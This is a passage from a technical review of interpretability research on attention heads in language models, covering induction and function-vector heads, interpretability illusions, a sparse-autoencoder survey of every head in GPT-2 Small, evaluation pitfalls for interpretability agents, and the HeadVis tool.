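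Disabling the top-ranked heads did far more damage than disabling random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 per cent of answers to retrieval questions stayed close to the original, compared with 85 per cent when the team disabled the same number of random heads. The heads matter, but this doesn't establish that "retrieval" is the right name for what they do. Disabling the retrieval heads left 33 per cent of knowledge-recall answers intact, slightly fewer than the 38 per cent left after disabling the knowledge-recall heads themselves. The two groups did separate as expected in Qwen3-8B, and in Llama on a different measure of similarity between answers. Ma and colleagues list three limitations: the functions were predefined, each subquestion was assumed to need one function, and each head was assumed to serve one.

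### Choosing a score: induction heads and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads using only literal copying, but they argued that these heads play a major part in a model's general ability to use what came earlier in its prompt, known as in-context learning. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, described induction heads as "assumed critical" for this ability, though it also asked for more ablation studies.

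*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2023) described function-vector heads, a rival explanation to induction heads. The heads with the largest effect on few-shot prompts, which teach a task by example, attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But several of them did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens. A researcher who looked only at few-shot prompts might have called all of them induction heads, and one who relied on the random-token score would have missed some of them.

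Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on random repeated tokens, and a function-vector score, which measures how far a head restores the right answer in the experiment of Todd and colleagues. Let $\bar a^{\,t}$ be the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ a prompt with shuffled example answers, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ the model's output for the right answer $y$. The score is

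$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

averaged over prompts and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Yet the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the same was true the other way round. An experiment that removes induction heads therefore also removes some heads with fairly high function-vector scores.

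To measure how much each kind of head mattered, they replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks not used to calculate the scores. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so a study of only very small models could have missed the difference.

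The choice of measure mattered even more. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers were using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt suggest calling the older measure "token-loss difference".

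Their comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. They selected these heads by their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens. Testing on new tasks doesn't remove that advantage. When they kept the top function-vector heads in place, they kept heads already known to affect few-shot answers, so the remaining induction heads were always likely to matter less. The experiment still shows that a high induction score is a poor guide to which heads few-shot tasks depend on.

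*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to three models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. All three showed the same split, in which removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more and removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. The two unusual models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the balance also varies with the model's design.

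The newer category, function-vector heads, also has problems. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the example answers and found that some of them work against the correct prediction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined a suggestion that function-vector heads are largely the same as "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA. In Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent on the pattern ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent on ABB. Disabling the symbolic induction heads then lowered accuracy on ABA to 65 per cent but did not change accuracy on ABB. How much the two categories overlap seems to depend on which pattern a researcher tests.

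### Reading the top examples

Researchers usually work out what a unit does by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The clearest demonstration that this can mislead concerns neurons, not attention heads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual dimensions of BERT's final layer, which they call neurons. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 included several asking about the meaning of a song. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described dated events, such as a football club's stadium talks and an air battle in 1940. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

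The team then tested how common the problem was. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded whether they saw a pattern in each. They did not know whether a set contained top examples for a neuron, top examples for a random direction, or randomly selected sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
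| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. In about half the sets of unrelated sentences, at least one annotator still saw a pattern. The team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four text collections.

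Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion, apart from annotator error. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ from one collection to the next. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied how attention heads work with neurons that predict a particular next token, and it followed this advice in part. Each of its sets of top prompts came from at least two sources, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Attention heads can mislead in a similar way, as the line-width head did before researchers examined it on ordinary text.

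### Naming a pattern and deciding what to pursue

The simplest way to name a new pattern is to compare it with an old one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models learn from examples to add one to the answer of every sum. It proposed a mechanism called "function induction", partly because its structure resembled that of induction heads. The analogy gave the researchers a specific hypothesis, and further experiments in three other models gave promising results. But because of the name, a later survey could easily count the mechanism as another kind of induction when it may be a separate family.

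Published names for attention heads can also be too broad. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked two of them. One was from a study of indirect object identification by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The name may fit the original task, but it doesn't describe what the head does most of the time on ordinary text.

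In their second check, Haklay and colleagues tested 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that Prakash and colleagues (2024) had called value fetchers, using 500 examples for each head. In each example, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what one box contains. The heads were supposed to find the right object and copy it. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the examples. The best head did so in 90 per cent of them and the worst in 2 per cent. For five heads, the output most strongly favoured one of the wrong objects more than half the time. Some of these heads may well help as part of a group, but using one name for all 40 hides large differences between them.

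Familiar results are also easier to pursue. A researcher who finds what looks like an induction head can run standard tests and compare the results with earlier papers. Olsson and colleagues listed the head they couldn't identify as an unexplained curiosity, and Katzy and colleagues left the undocumented patterns they found for future work. These two cases can't show how often researchers drop unfamiliar findings.

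### How uneven recognition distorts a count

A made-up example shows how much researchers' expectations can matter. Suppose an attention layer has 1,000 features, of which 200 belong to familiar families. Researchers examine all 1,000 and recognise what a feature does 90 per cent of the time if it is familiar and 30 per cent if it isn't.

| | Features | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
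| Familiar families | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Other families | 800 | 240 | 560 |
| Whole layer | 1,000 | 420 | 580 |

The report describes 420 features, of which 180, or 43 per cent, are familiar. The true share is 20 per cent, so the report overstates how common familiar features are, even if every description in it is correct.

In general, let $p$ be the true share of familiar features, $r_f$ the rate at which researchers recognise them and $r_o$ the rate for all others. The share in the report is then

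$$\frac{p\,r_f}{p\,r_f + (1-p)\,r_o}$$

The layer has one familiar feature for every four others. Researchers are three times as likely to recognise the familiar ones, so their report contains three familiar features for every four others, or 43 per cent. If they were ten times as likely, they would report the same 43 per cent for a layer in which only 7 per cent of features were familiar. Readers can therefore learn little about the layer from the reported share unless they also know how recognition rates differ, and they cannot work this out from a report that leaves out the 580 unrecognised features.

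### Checking a method against known heads

Researchers often test a new method by seeing whether it finds heads that others have already described. This is a useful check for false findings, because a method that picks out the name movers in GPT-2 Small is probably not just producing noise.

The same check gives little information about what a method misses. In the example above, the researchers would find 90 per cent of the known features in such a test, although they recognised only 42 per cent of the layer. A method that could detect only familiar families might score even higher. And if developers keep adjusting a method until it recovers the known heads, they may, without noticing, make it worse at finding anything else.

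### Automated labellers and research agents

Many research groups now use language models to label features, because there are far too many for people to read. Typically, a person chooses which examples or measurements to give the model, and the model writes a description. If the model is given only top examples from one collection of texts, it is subject to the same illusion as a human reader. A research agent also designs its own experiments, which could in principle make the search depend less on human expectations.

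Haklay and colleagues built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They told the agent which heads and MLP layers were in each of six published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 Small. For each component, the agent could look at attention patterns, patch in activations from other prompts and check which tokens the component's output favoured. It then wrote several hypotheses and planned more experiments, for an average of 4.5 rounds. Claude grouped the components by function, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those in the original papers.

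The set-up contained expectations of its own. People had already chosen the components, so the agent could not discover that an important head was missing from the circuit. The agent was asked for one hypothesis that covered most prompts, which is awkward for a head that does two unrelated things. It was also told repeatedly to test whether a head carried information about position or about meaning. The grouping step had to put every component into a group. GPT-5, the judge, had to match each explanation to one from the original paper, so it would have to count a correct description of something new as the nearest published role.

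The agent often agreed with the published explanations, though rarely on every component. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well. That was surprising because only the agent had tested its ideas on new prompts. Haklay and colleagues point out that a score based on final answers does not take this testing into account.

Haklay and colleagues also found that agreement could come from memory. When they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the circuit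 but still described an algorithm broadly like the published one. The researchers think such guesses are easier because the literature contains only a small set of well-established behaviours.

The agent was using the experimental evidence at least in part, not just its memory. When the team mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results for the indirect-object task, the agent's performance held up until the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, then fell sharply. Its good performance at moderate noise levels could mean that it was relying on memory or that the real pattern was still visible.

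The researchers conclude that agreement with published explanations is an unreliable score, because the explanations may be wrong or incomplete and a model may know or guess them. The score is also a problem for a search that aims at completeness, because developers who use it to choose between agents will tend to favour the ones that reproduce the existing catalogue.

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change little. The team swaps the QK circuits of two heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, measures how much the model's predictions change, and then does the same for their OV circuits. The distance between the heads is

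$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the original predictions and those after the swap. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups in the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five tasks tested, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

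These scores suggest that the published groups reflect something real in the models, though on one task the scores were barely above zero. The agent's best attempts beat the published groups on three of the five tasks, but picking the best of several attempts overstates the result. The new score also leaves much of the problem unsolved, because it compares only heads that belong to a known circuit, uses prompts from a known task, and does not test whether a group's name is right. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

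### Do models simply rely on the familiar families?

Researchers may keep finding the same families because those families are common and important. Copying earlier text and tracking the previous token are useful almost everywhere in language, so we would expect models to learn to do both. There is good evidence that models rely on induction heads, which copy earlier text, in some settings. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

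But this task requires a model to learn which tokens follow which, and induction heads are well suited to that. On the few-shot tasks in Yin and Steinhardt, many induction heads mattered no more than random heads. A family of heads can be essential for one task and nearly irrelevant to another, so testing how much a model relies on it in general requires a broad sample of text.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes a sensible start by disabling the most induction-like 2 per cent of heads in each layer and then, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random. But random heads may do very little, in which case almost any known family would look important beside them. A stricter test would disable everything researchers have not been able to name. If models rely mainly on known families, performance on ordinary text should fall only a little. A large fall would mean that researchers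 have yet to identify important features.

Finding out whether familiar families are common requires a different experiment. Researchers could draw features at random, hide how each one scored on known tests, spend equal time on each and report how many they failed to understand. They could then spend more time on the failures. If familiar features really are common, their share should stay high as researchers understand more of the others, but it should fall if it was high because familiar features are easier to recognize. In the invented layer, raising recognition of unfamiliar features from 30 to 60 per cent would lower the reported share of familiar features from 43 to 27 per cent.

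The two experiments could also give different results. Familiar families might make up only a fifth of a layer's features but still account for most of its effect on ordinary text. Researchers would then be right that models rely on these families, but would have overestimated how much of the layer they had catalogued.

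## What did an inspection of every head in GPT-2 Small find and miss?

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small and used the learned features to look for the roles of all 144 heads. Most of the searches described so far started with a behaviour or a task and looked for heads that fitted it, including Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification in the same model. This is the most explicit attempt at a complete survey, so we can learn a good deal from its gaps about how complete the search is.

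### From a layer's dictionary to a single head

An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads together, which makes it hard to tell what each head contributed. The team therefore trained its SAEs one step earlier, on the weighted sum $z_k$ that each head $k$ computes over the attended tokens before $W_O$ writes the result into the residual stream. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, they joined the 64-number $z_k$ vectors of all 12 heads end to end and trained the SAE to reconstruct the resulting 768-number vector. The remaining step is linear, so they expected to find the same features as in the layer's final output.

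Each learned direction $d_i$ has 768 numbers too, so it can be cut into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, and the head's share is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE features, shows these shares for the team's dictionaries. One feature in layer 5 has the automatic label "references to families or groups", and the token it promotes most is "aceae", the ending of plant family names. Head 5.7 has a share of 0.35 and the next highest, head 5.4, has 0.11, while equal shares would be 0.08 each. No head has a majority by this measure, but head 5.7 accounts for about 72 per cent if one squares the lengths of the slices before comparing them, which is the usual way to divide up a vector's length. Whether a feature belongs to one head or several therefore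 depends partly on whether the lengths are squared.

The shares come from the SAE's weights, so they don't show which heads produce the feature on a real text. For that, the team used a second measure called direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the bias, a feature's strength is a sum with one term per head:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_{i,k}\cdot z_k$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is the slice of the encoder's weights for head $k$. If the attention pattern is held fixed, each term also splits into contributions from the attended tokens, which shows which earlier words supplied the feature. This measure takes more computing, so the survey ranked features by $h_{i,k}$. The two rankings were broadly similar on the heads the team compared, with exceptions such as head 8.5, and the team recommends the second measure to anyone who repeats the survey.

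### Three recurring families and a detector for one

The team also trained SAEs on one layer each of GELU-2L, a two-layer model, and Google's Gemma-2B. Three feature families turned up in all three models:

- Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier in the text.
- Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question that starts with "Which".
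- High-level context features stay active through most of a text on one subject, such as pets.

Kissane and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't expect them to be close to a complete set. In GPT-2 Small they also found features for succession, duplicate tokens, name moving and copy suppression, all of which match heads already in the catalogue. A less expected feature in layer 9 predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a". This seems to require checking two conditions at once, which the team had thought of as work for an MLP layer. They acknowledged that earlier research made the familiar families easier to spot and probably led them to show too many examples of those families.

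Their work on GELU-2L shows how much a count can change once researchers can detect a family of features. The team first examined one feature that predicts "board" by induction. Head 1.6, an induction head, accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's strength. They then searched the dictionary of 16,384 features for others in which head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6, and found 586.

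To check that these features did induction, the team took the token each feature promoted most and sampled 200 texts containing it. An induction feature should be inactive just before the token's first appearance, then become active when the preceding token recurs. Of the 586 features, 450 behaved this way more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 3 of 500 features with little connection to head 1.6. The team calls the method crude and expects both false positives and false negatives.

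The 586 features make up about 5 per cent of the dictionary's live features, those active at least once in 100,000 inputs. All of them are induction features, so finding them added no new family. The team built no such detector for the two context families, and could not have built one for a family it had never noticed, so a comparison of family sizes would favour induction. The true number of induction features may be higher still, because the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a dictionary of 16,384 features is too small to hold one induction feature per token.

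Head 1.6 did more than induction. Ablating it also switched off several features for predicting program code. On tokens where a feature for variable names had been active, the model's loss rose from 0.26 to 0.77, while ablating a different head in the same layer barely changed the loss.

### Ten features for each head

For each head in the survey, Robert Krzyzanowski took the ten features in which that head had the largest share. He looked at the texts that most activated each feature, the earlier tokens that contributed to it and the tokens it promoted, then noted what the ten features had in common.

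In layers 0 to 3, he mostly found features for single tokens and short fixed phrases. Six of the ten features for head 0.1 were variants of "of". Features in the middle of the model were more abstract, such as those of head 7.9, which concerned reasons and justifications in phrases like "just because" and "for which". In the last layer, most features again concerned grammar or completed common word pairs. Some heads matched known types, such as head 4.11, whose ten features all suggested that it was a previous-token head. Others were of types not in the catalogue. Each of the ten features for head 8.1 copied a preposition from earlier in the text, such as "with" or "from", so the team called it a preposition mover.

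Krzyzanowski worked up from the bottom layer and counted 39 heads with a surprising grouping that he had not seen in an earlier head. This suggests a much wider range of behaviour than the three recurring families. However, he was comparing heads within one model, so the figure is not a count of discoveries new to the field. It also depends on how finely one person sorts features.

He then classified the heads by whether their ten features belonged together:

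| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Exactly two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Outside the first row, 130 heads had at least one feature that didn't fit with the rest. Kissane and colleagues infer that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different things.

The evidence can rule out a single role much more reliably than it can confirm one. If a head strongly writes one feature for dates and another for web addresses, an account of the head that mentions only dates is wrong, whatever its other features are. But if the ten features inspected are all related, an eleventh could still be unrelated. Even a random sample of ten would have about a one in three chance of missing a role that made up a tenth of the head's features. The 14 heads are therefore candidates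 for having a single role, which is how the team describes them.

The paper calls its 90 per cent figure a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads. This holds only if every judgement that two features are unrelated was correct, and the paper concedes elsewhere that some may not have been. The annotator may have missed an abstract pattern that connected the features, or the SAE may have learned a feature that doesn't reflect what the head does. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 tracked the subject of a text, but the subjects were unrelated, so Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic. The team says it could also be called a general context head with one role. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having a single role would lower the figure from 90 to 85 per cent. Most heads would still count as doing several things, but that might change under a much broader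 definition of a single role.

### Checks that did not rely on the SAEs

An SAE can produce features that are easy to interpret but have little effect on the model's output, so the team tested some of its findings by other means. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it performs two unrelated tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing the random-looking strings at the end of shortened web addresses. The team wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the 12 heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most in both cases.

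This is good evidence that head 10.2 is polysemantic, but it is only one head out of 130. When the team looked for the proposed behaviours of other heads in ordinary text, the results were messier. Their first descriptions were often too broad. For instance, they described one head's behaviour as "succession" when it only handled succession of whole numbers. Many of the survey's other labels may also be too broad.

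#### Long and short prefixes

Researchers had wondered for some time why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 tended to respond only when at least two consecutive tokens matched an earlier sequence, as when predicting C after "A B C … A B". The features of head 5.5 mostly needed just one matching token.

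The team tested this on random tokens, varying how many matched. With one matching token, head 5.1 had an average induction score below 0.3, which rose above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token. The team then took real passages with a match of two or more tokens and replaced one token to leave a one-token match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

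The usual test for induction heads would have hidden this difference, because nearly every position in its repeated block comes after a long match with earlier text, so both heads should score well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) had already described long-prefix induction in a two-layer model, where both induction heads did it. Kissane and Krzyzanowski didn't know of that result when they began, so they found a real behaviour by reading the features, without looking for it. They also found that these two heads in GPT-2 Small specialise, which was new.

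Later work has continued to divide induction heads into narrower types. He et al. report "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters instead of whole tokens. Even for induction, the best-studied family of heads, a survey's label can leave out much of what a head does.

#### The positional signal

In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads pass on information about the first "John" that helps later heads avoid it. Wang and colleagues had shown that this information concerned position but could not say exactly what it was. Kissane and colleagues investigated it with their layer 5 dictionary, in which hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in at least one prompt. When they ablated these features one at a time, only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three responded to a repeated token and seemed to depend on whether its first copy came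 before or after the word "and".

The team then tested this idea without the SAE, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of John, but kept the first "John" on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference. In the other version they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43 per cent. On this scale, 0 per cent is the result of setting those outputs to zero.

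This rules out the name's absolute position and the distance between its two mentions. Another possibility is the order of the names. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* describes the positional information as whether the name to be predicted comes first or second. The original prompts can't distinguish this from position relative to "and", because the first name always comes before "and" and the second always after it. Changing "and" to "alongside" keeps the names in the same order, so the large drop shows that order alone isn't enough.

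Kissane and colleagues' proposal that the signal depends solely on "and" is probably too strong. The model retained 68 per cent when "plus" replaced "and", and 29 per cent when "including" did. The heads may treat some of these words as partial substitutes for "and", or the order of the names may supply part of the signal.

The team used the same features to study the S-inhibition heads, whose attention patterns Wang and colleagues had said they did not understand. The team followed one route, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. This route lowered the name mover's attention to the name after "and" in sentences that begin "When Mary and John", as expected, but raised it in sentences that begin "When John and Mary", where that name is the right answer. The heads therefore partly promote the right name, although they are named only for suppressing the wrong one. Eight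 pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variation in the attention scores along this route.

These results suggest that the SAEs are a good source of hypotheses. They are weaker evidence for the value of the survey, because the team found the positional features by studying a known task and ablating one feature after another, not by reading ten features per head.

### What the survey could not see

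The 12 heads in each layer share one dictionary, which has 49,152 features in layers 5 and 7 and 24,576 in the other ten layers. The survey looked at ten features per head, so it covered at most 120 features per layer, or about 0.5 per cent of the smaller dictionaries and 0.25 per cent of the larger ones. Excluding dead features would raise those fractions somewhat, but not enough to matter.

The ten features were also not a fair sample. A feature ranked highly if one head contributed a large share of it, regardless of how often it was active or how much it affected the model's predictions. A feature that appeared a few times in a million tokens could displace one that appeared in every paragraph. The ranking also left out features that several heads produce together, such as the GELU-2L feature for questions starting with "Which", to which three heads each contributed more than 10 per cent.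 Kissane and colleagues say that the survey misses behaviour that depends on several heads and doesn't explain what a whole layer does. It also doesn't cover QK circuits.

Short texts also limited the survey. The team trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while GPT-2 Small can read 1,024. A head that mainly retrieves information from 500 tokens back could not have done so in these passages. The features that the survey calls "long-range context" therefore reach back a paragraph or so at most.

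Krzyzanowski spent little time on each head and read the examples quickly, as the team acknowledged. For some heads in the indirect-object circuit, none of the top ten features suggested a role in that circuit. The team suggests, plausibly, that this may not be their main role. If so, the survey can miss a role that researchers have already shown to matter, and it could as easily miss roles that nobody has studied.

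Some features may not have been in the dictionaries. On ordinary text, the SAEs preserved between 76 and 99 per cent of each layer's effect on prediction, as measured by the loss-recovered score. But when the team substituted them into the model for the indirect-object task, only those for layers 1 to 6 worked well. The SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had noticeable errors, and these layers contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so the team could not trace the full circuit. One possible reason is that late layers have a separate feature for each name, and each one appears too rarely for the SAE to learn it. A dictionary can evidently do well on average and still lack the features for a particular task, and reading the features it does have more carefully would not make up for the missing ones.

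Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, provides an outside check on the survey. *Copy Suppression* reports that it has one main role across the whole range of training text, and a head with such a clear and well-documented role should have been one of the easiest to recognise. The survey's table of notable heads doesn't include it, though the table is only a selection. The team did find a suppression feature in layer 10 that came mostly from this head, but they found it while browsing features, and they suspected that their late-layer SAEs lacked others of the same kind.

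### What the annotator did and did not know

Krzyzanowski mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied. So when he called head 3.0 a duplicate-token head because eight of its ten features fit that description, he was probably not repeating something he had read. This makes his agreement with earlier researchers better evidence than if he had known their findings.

But he did know the families. He had written the detector for induction features before he began the survey, and the team had already looked for matches with successor and name-mover heads. Someone who knows what a duplicate-token feature looks like will recognise one in any head, even without knowing the head's history, but hiding the heads' identities doesn't make unfamiliar features easier to recognise.

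Only one annotator also grouped the features, so nobody knows how often a second would have grouped them differently. The annotator had no lists of unrelated features for comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown with BERT that people see patterns even in sets of random sentences. A similar control here would have mixed in lists of ten features taken from different heads in the same layer. If some of those had also looked related, a few of the 14 candidates might be coincidences.

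### Did 90 per cent of heads resist interpretation?

The survey's best-known number comes from its claim that about 90 per cent of heads have more than one role. In arguing for attention superposition, He and colleagues wrongly cite the survey as reporting "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads in GPT-2". Krzyzanowski could conclude that heads had several roles only because he understood enough of their features to see that they were unrelated. In random samples of 30 live features per layer, the team judged an average of 80 per cent to be interpretable. Krzyzanowski did find layers 5 and 6 hard to read apart from their induction heads, but the paper gives no count of the heads he could not interpret.

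The survey suggests that researchers know something about most heads, but not how many other roles each one has. If 90 per cent of heads had resisted interpretation, researchers would know almost nothing about most of the model.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, also from 2024, likewise suggests that widespread failure is unlikely. The study used the weights of two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, to work out which tokens each head maps to which others, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in these pairs. GPT-4o found a pattern for 60 to 96 per cent of heads in each of the middle and upper layers, and for 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. In 80 per cent of the cases they checked, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

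A pattern may still describe only a small part of what a head does, and neither study measured how large a part. *Copy Suppression*, a paper devoted entirely to head 10.7, did measure this and explained 76.9 per cent of the head's impact.

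## What do attention heads do outside the tasks they were first studied on?

The survey of GPT-2 Small covered every head but spent little time on each. Luger and colleagues instead used HeadVis, a tool for viewing attention heads, to look closely at a few heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. Two of these heads already had names that came from a single task. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, researchers typically fix a set of tasks or inputs, find the heads that matter for them, and name the heads after the task or the pattern they saw. Such names can be too narrow. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warned that their own labels described what heads did on the prompt under study, and that they did not expect the heads to do only that on broader text.

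### From a plot of heads to pairs of features

HeadVis first plots every head in the model as a point. The user chooses the axes from measures such as layer, induction score, previous-token score and attention entropy (how widely the head spreads its attention). Heads at the extreme of some measure often do something a person can describe, so they are a good place to start.

The user then opens a head and looks at where it attends in passages from a broad dataset. The version that Luger and colleagues published groups the passages into ten bands by how strongly the head attends in them, so a user can check weak examples as well as strong ones. This helps protect against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in BERT, where the strongest examples alone suggested clear but wrong meanings.

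The third step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The team takes the token pairs for which the head writes its largest outputs and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. If tokens that look different to a reader fall into the same cluster, the head may be treating them alike. PCA can miss differences outside the plotted directions and show differences that have no effect on attention, so the team uses it only to suggest hypotheses.

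The last step, QK attribution, asks why a head attended from one particular token to another. Kamath and colleagues developed the method, which splits the score into pairs of features, like the formula given earlier for features defined as pairs. This works because the score is bilinear, or linear in each token's vector when the other is fixed. Their version also keeps track of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and leaving out the scaling factor, the score is

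$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_c z_a z'_c\, \left(v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_c\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

where $v_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $z_a$ and $z'_c$ are the strengths of features at the two tokens, $b$ is a fixed bias and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the dictionary misses. The tool lists the pairs by size, but the remaining terms also matter. A large term with the bias on the query side means that the head favours some kind of token whatever the current token is, and a large error term means that part of the score has no explanation.

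OV attribution does the same for the information that a head moves. The contribution of feature $c$ at the attended token to feature $t$ at the current token is

$$A_{ij}\; z'_c\, y_t \left(v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_c\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the strength of feature $t$ after the attention layer. Kamath and colleagues add this quantity up over heads to get the total influence that attention carries from one feature to the other, which also shows how much of it each head is responsible for.

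Both kinds of attribution need a good dictionary and readable labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that a feature can influence attention without corresponding to any token a reader would recognise. The top entry in a list of pairs may therefore be important but meaningless to the reader.

### Induction on rhymes and relatives

Induction heads were the easiest of the four cases. HeadVis computes the induction score on ordinary text instead of the repeated random tokens used in the original test, but both versions count only exact repeats. The early-layer heads that scored well mostly copied literally. In the middle layers, the team found heads that matched more loosely, and the score does not track loose matches.

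One head does induction on rhyme. In a poem, it attended most strongly from "gleam", which had not appeared earlier and so could not be an exact repeat. As in literal induction, OV attribution showed the head reading a newline at the attended token and promoting a newline as the prediction; only the rule for where to attend was looser. This attribution covers one pair of tokens and doesn't establish how much of the head's activity depends on rhyme. Other heads matched a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

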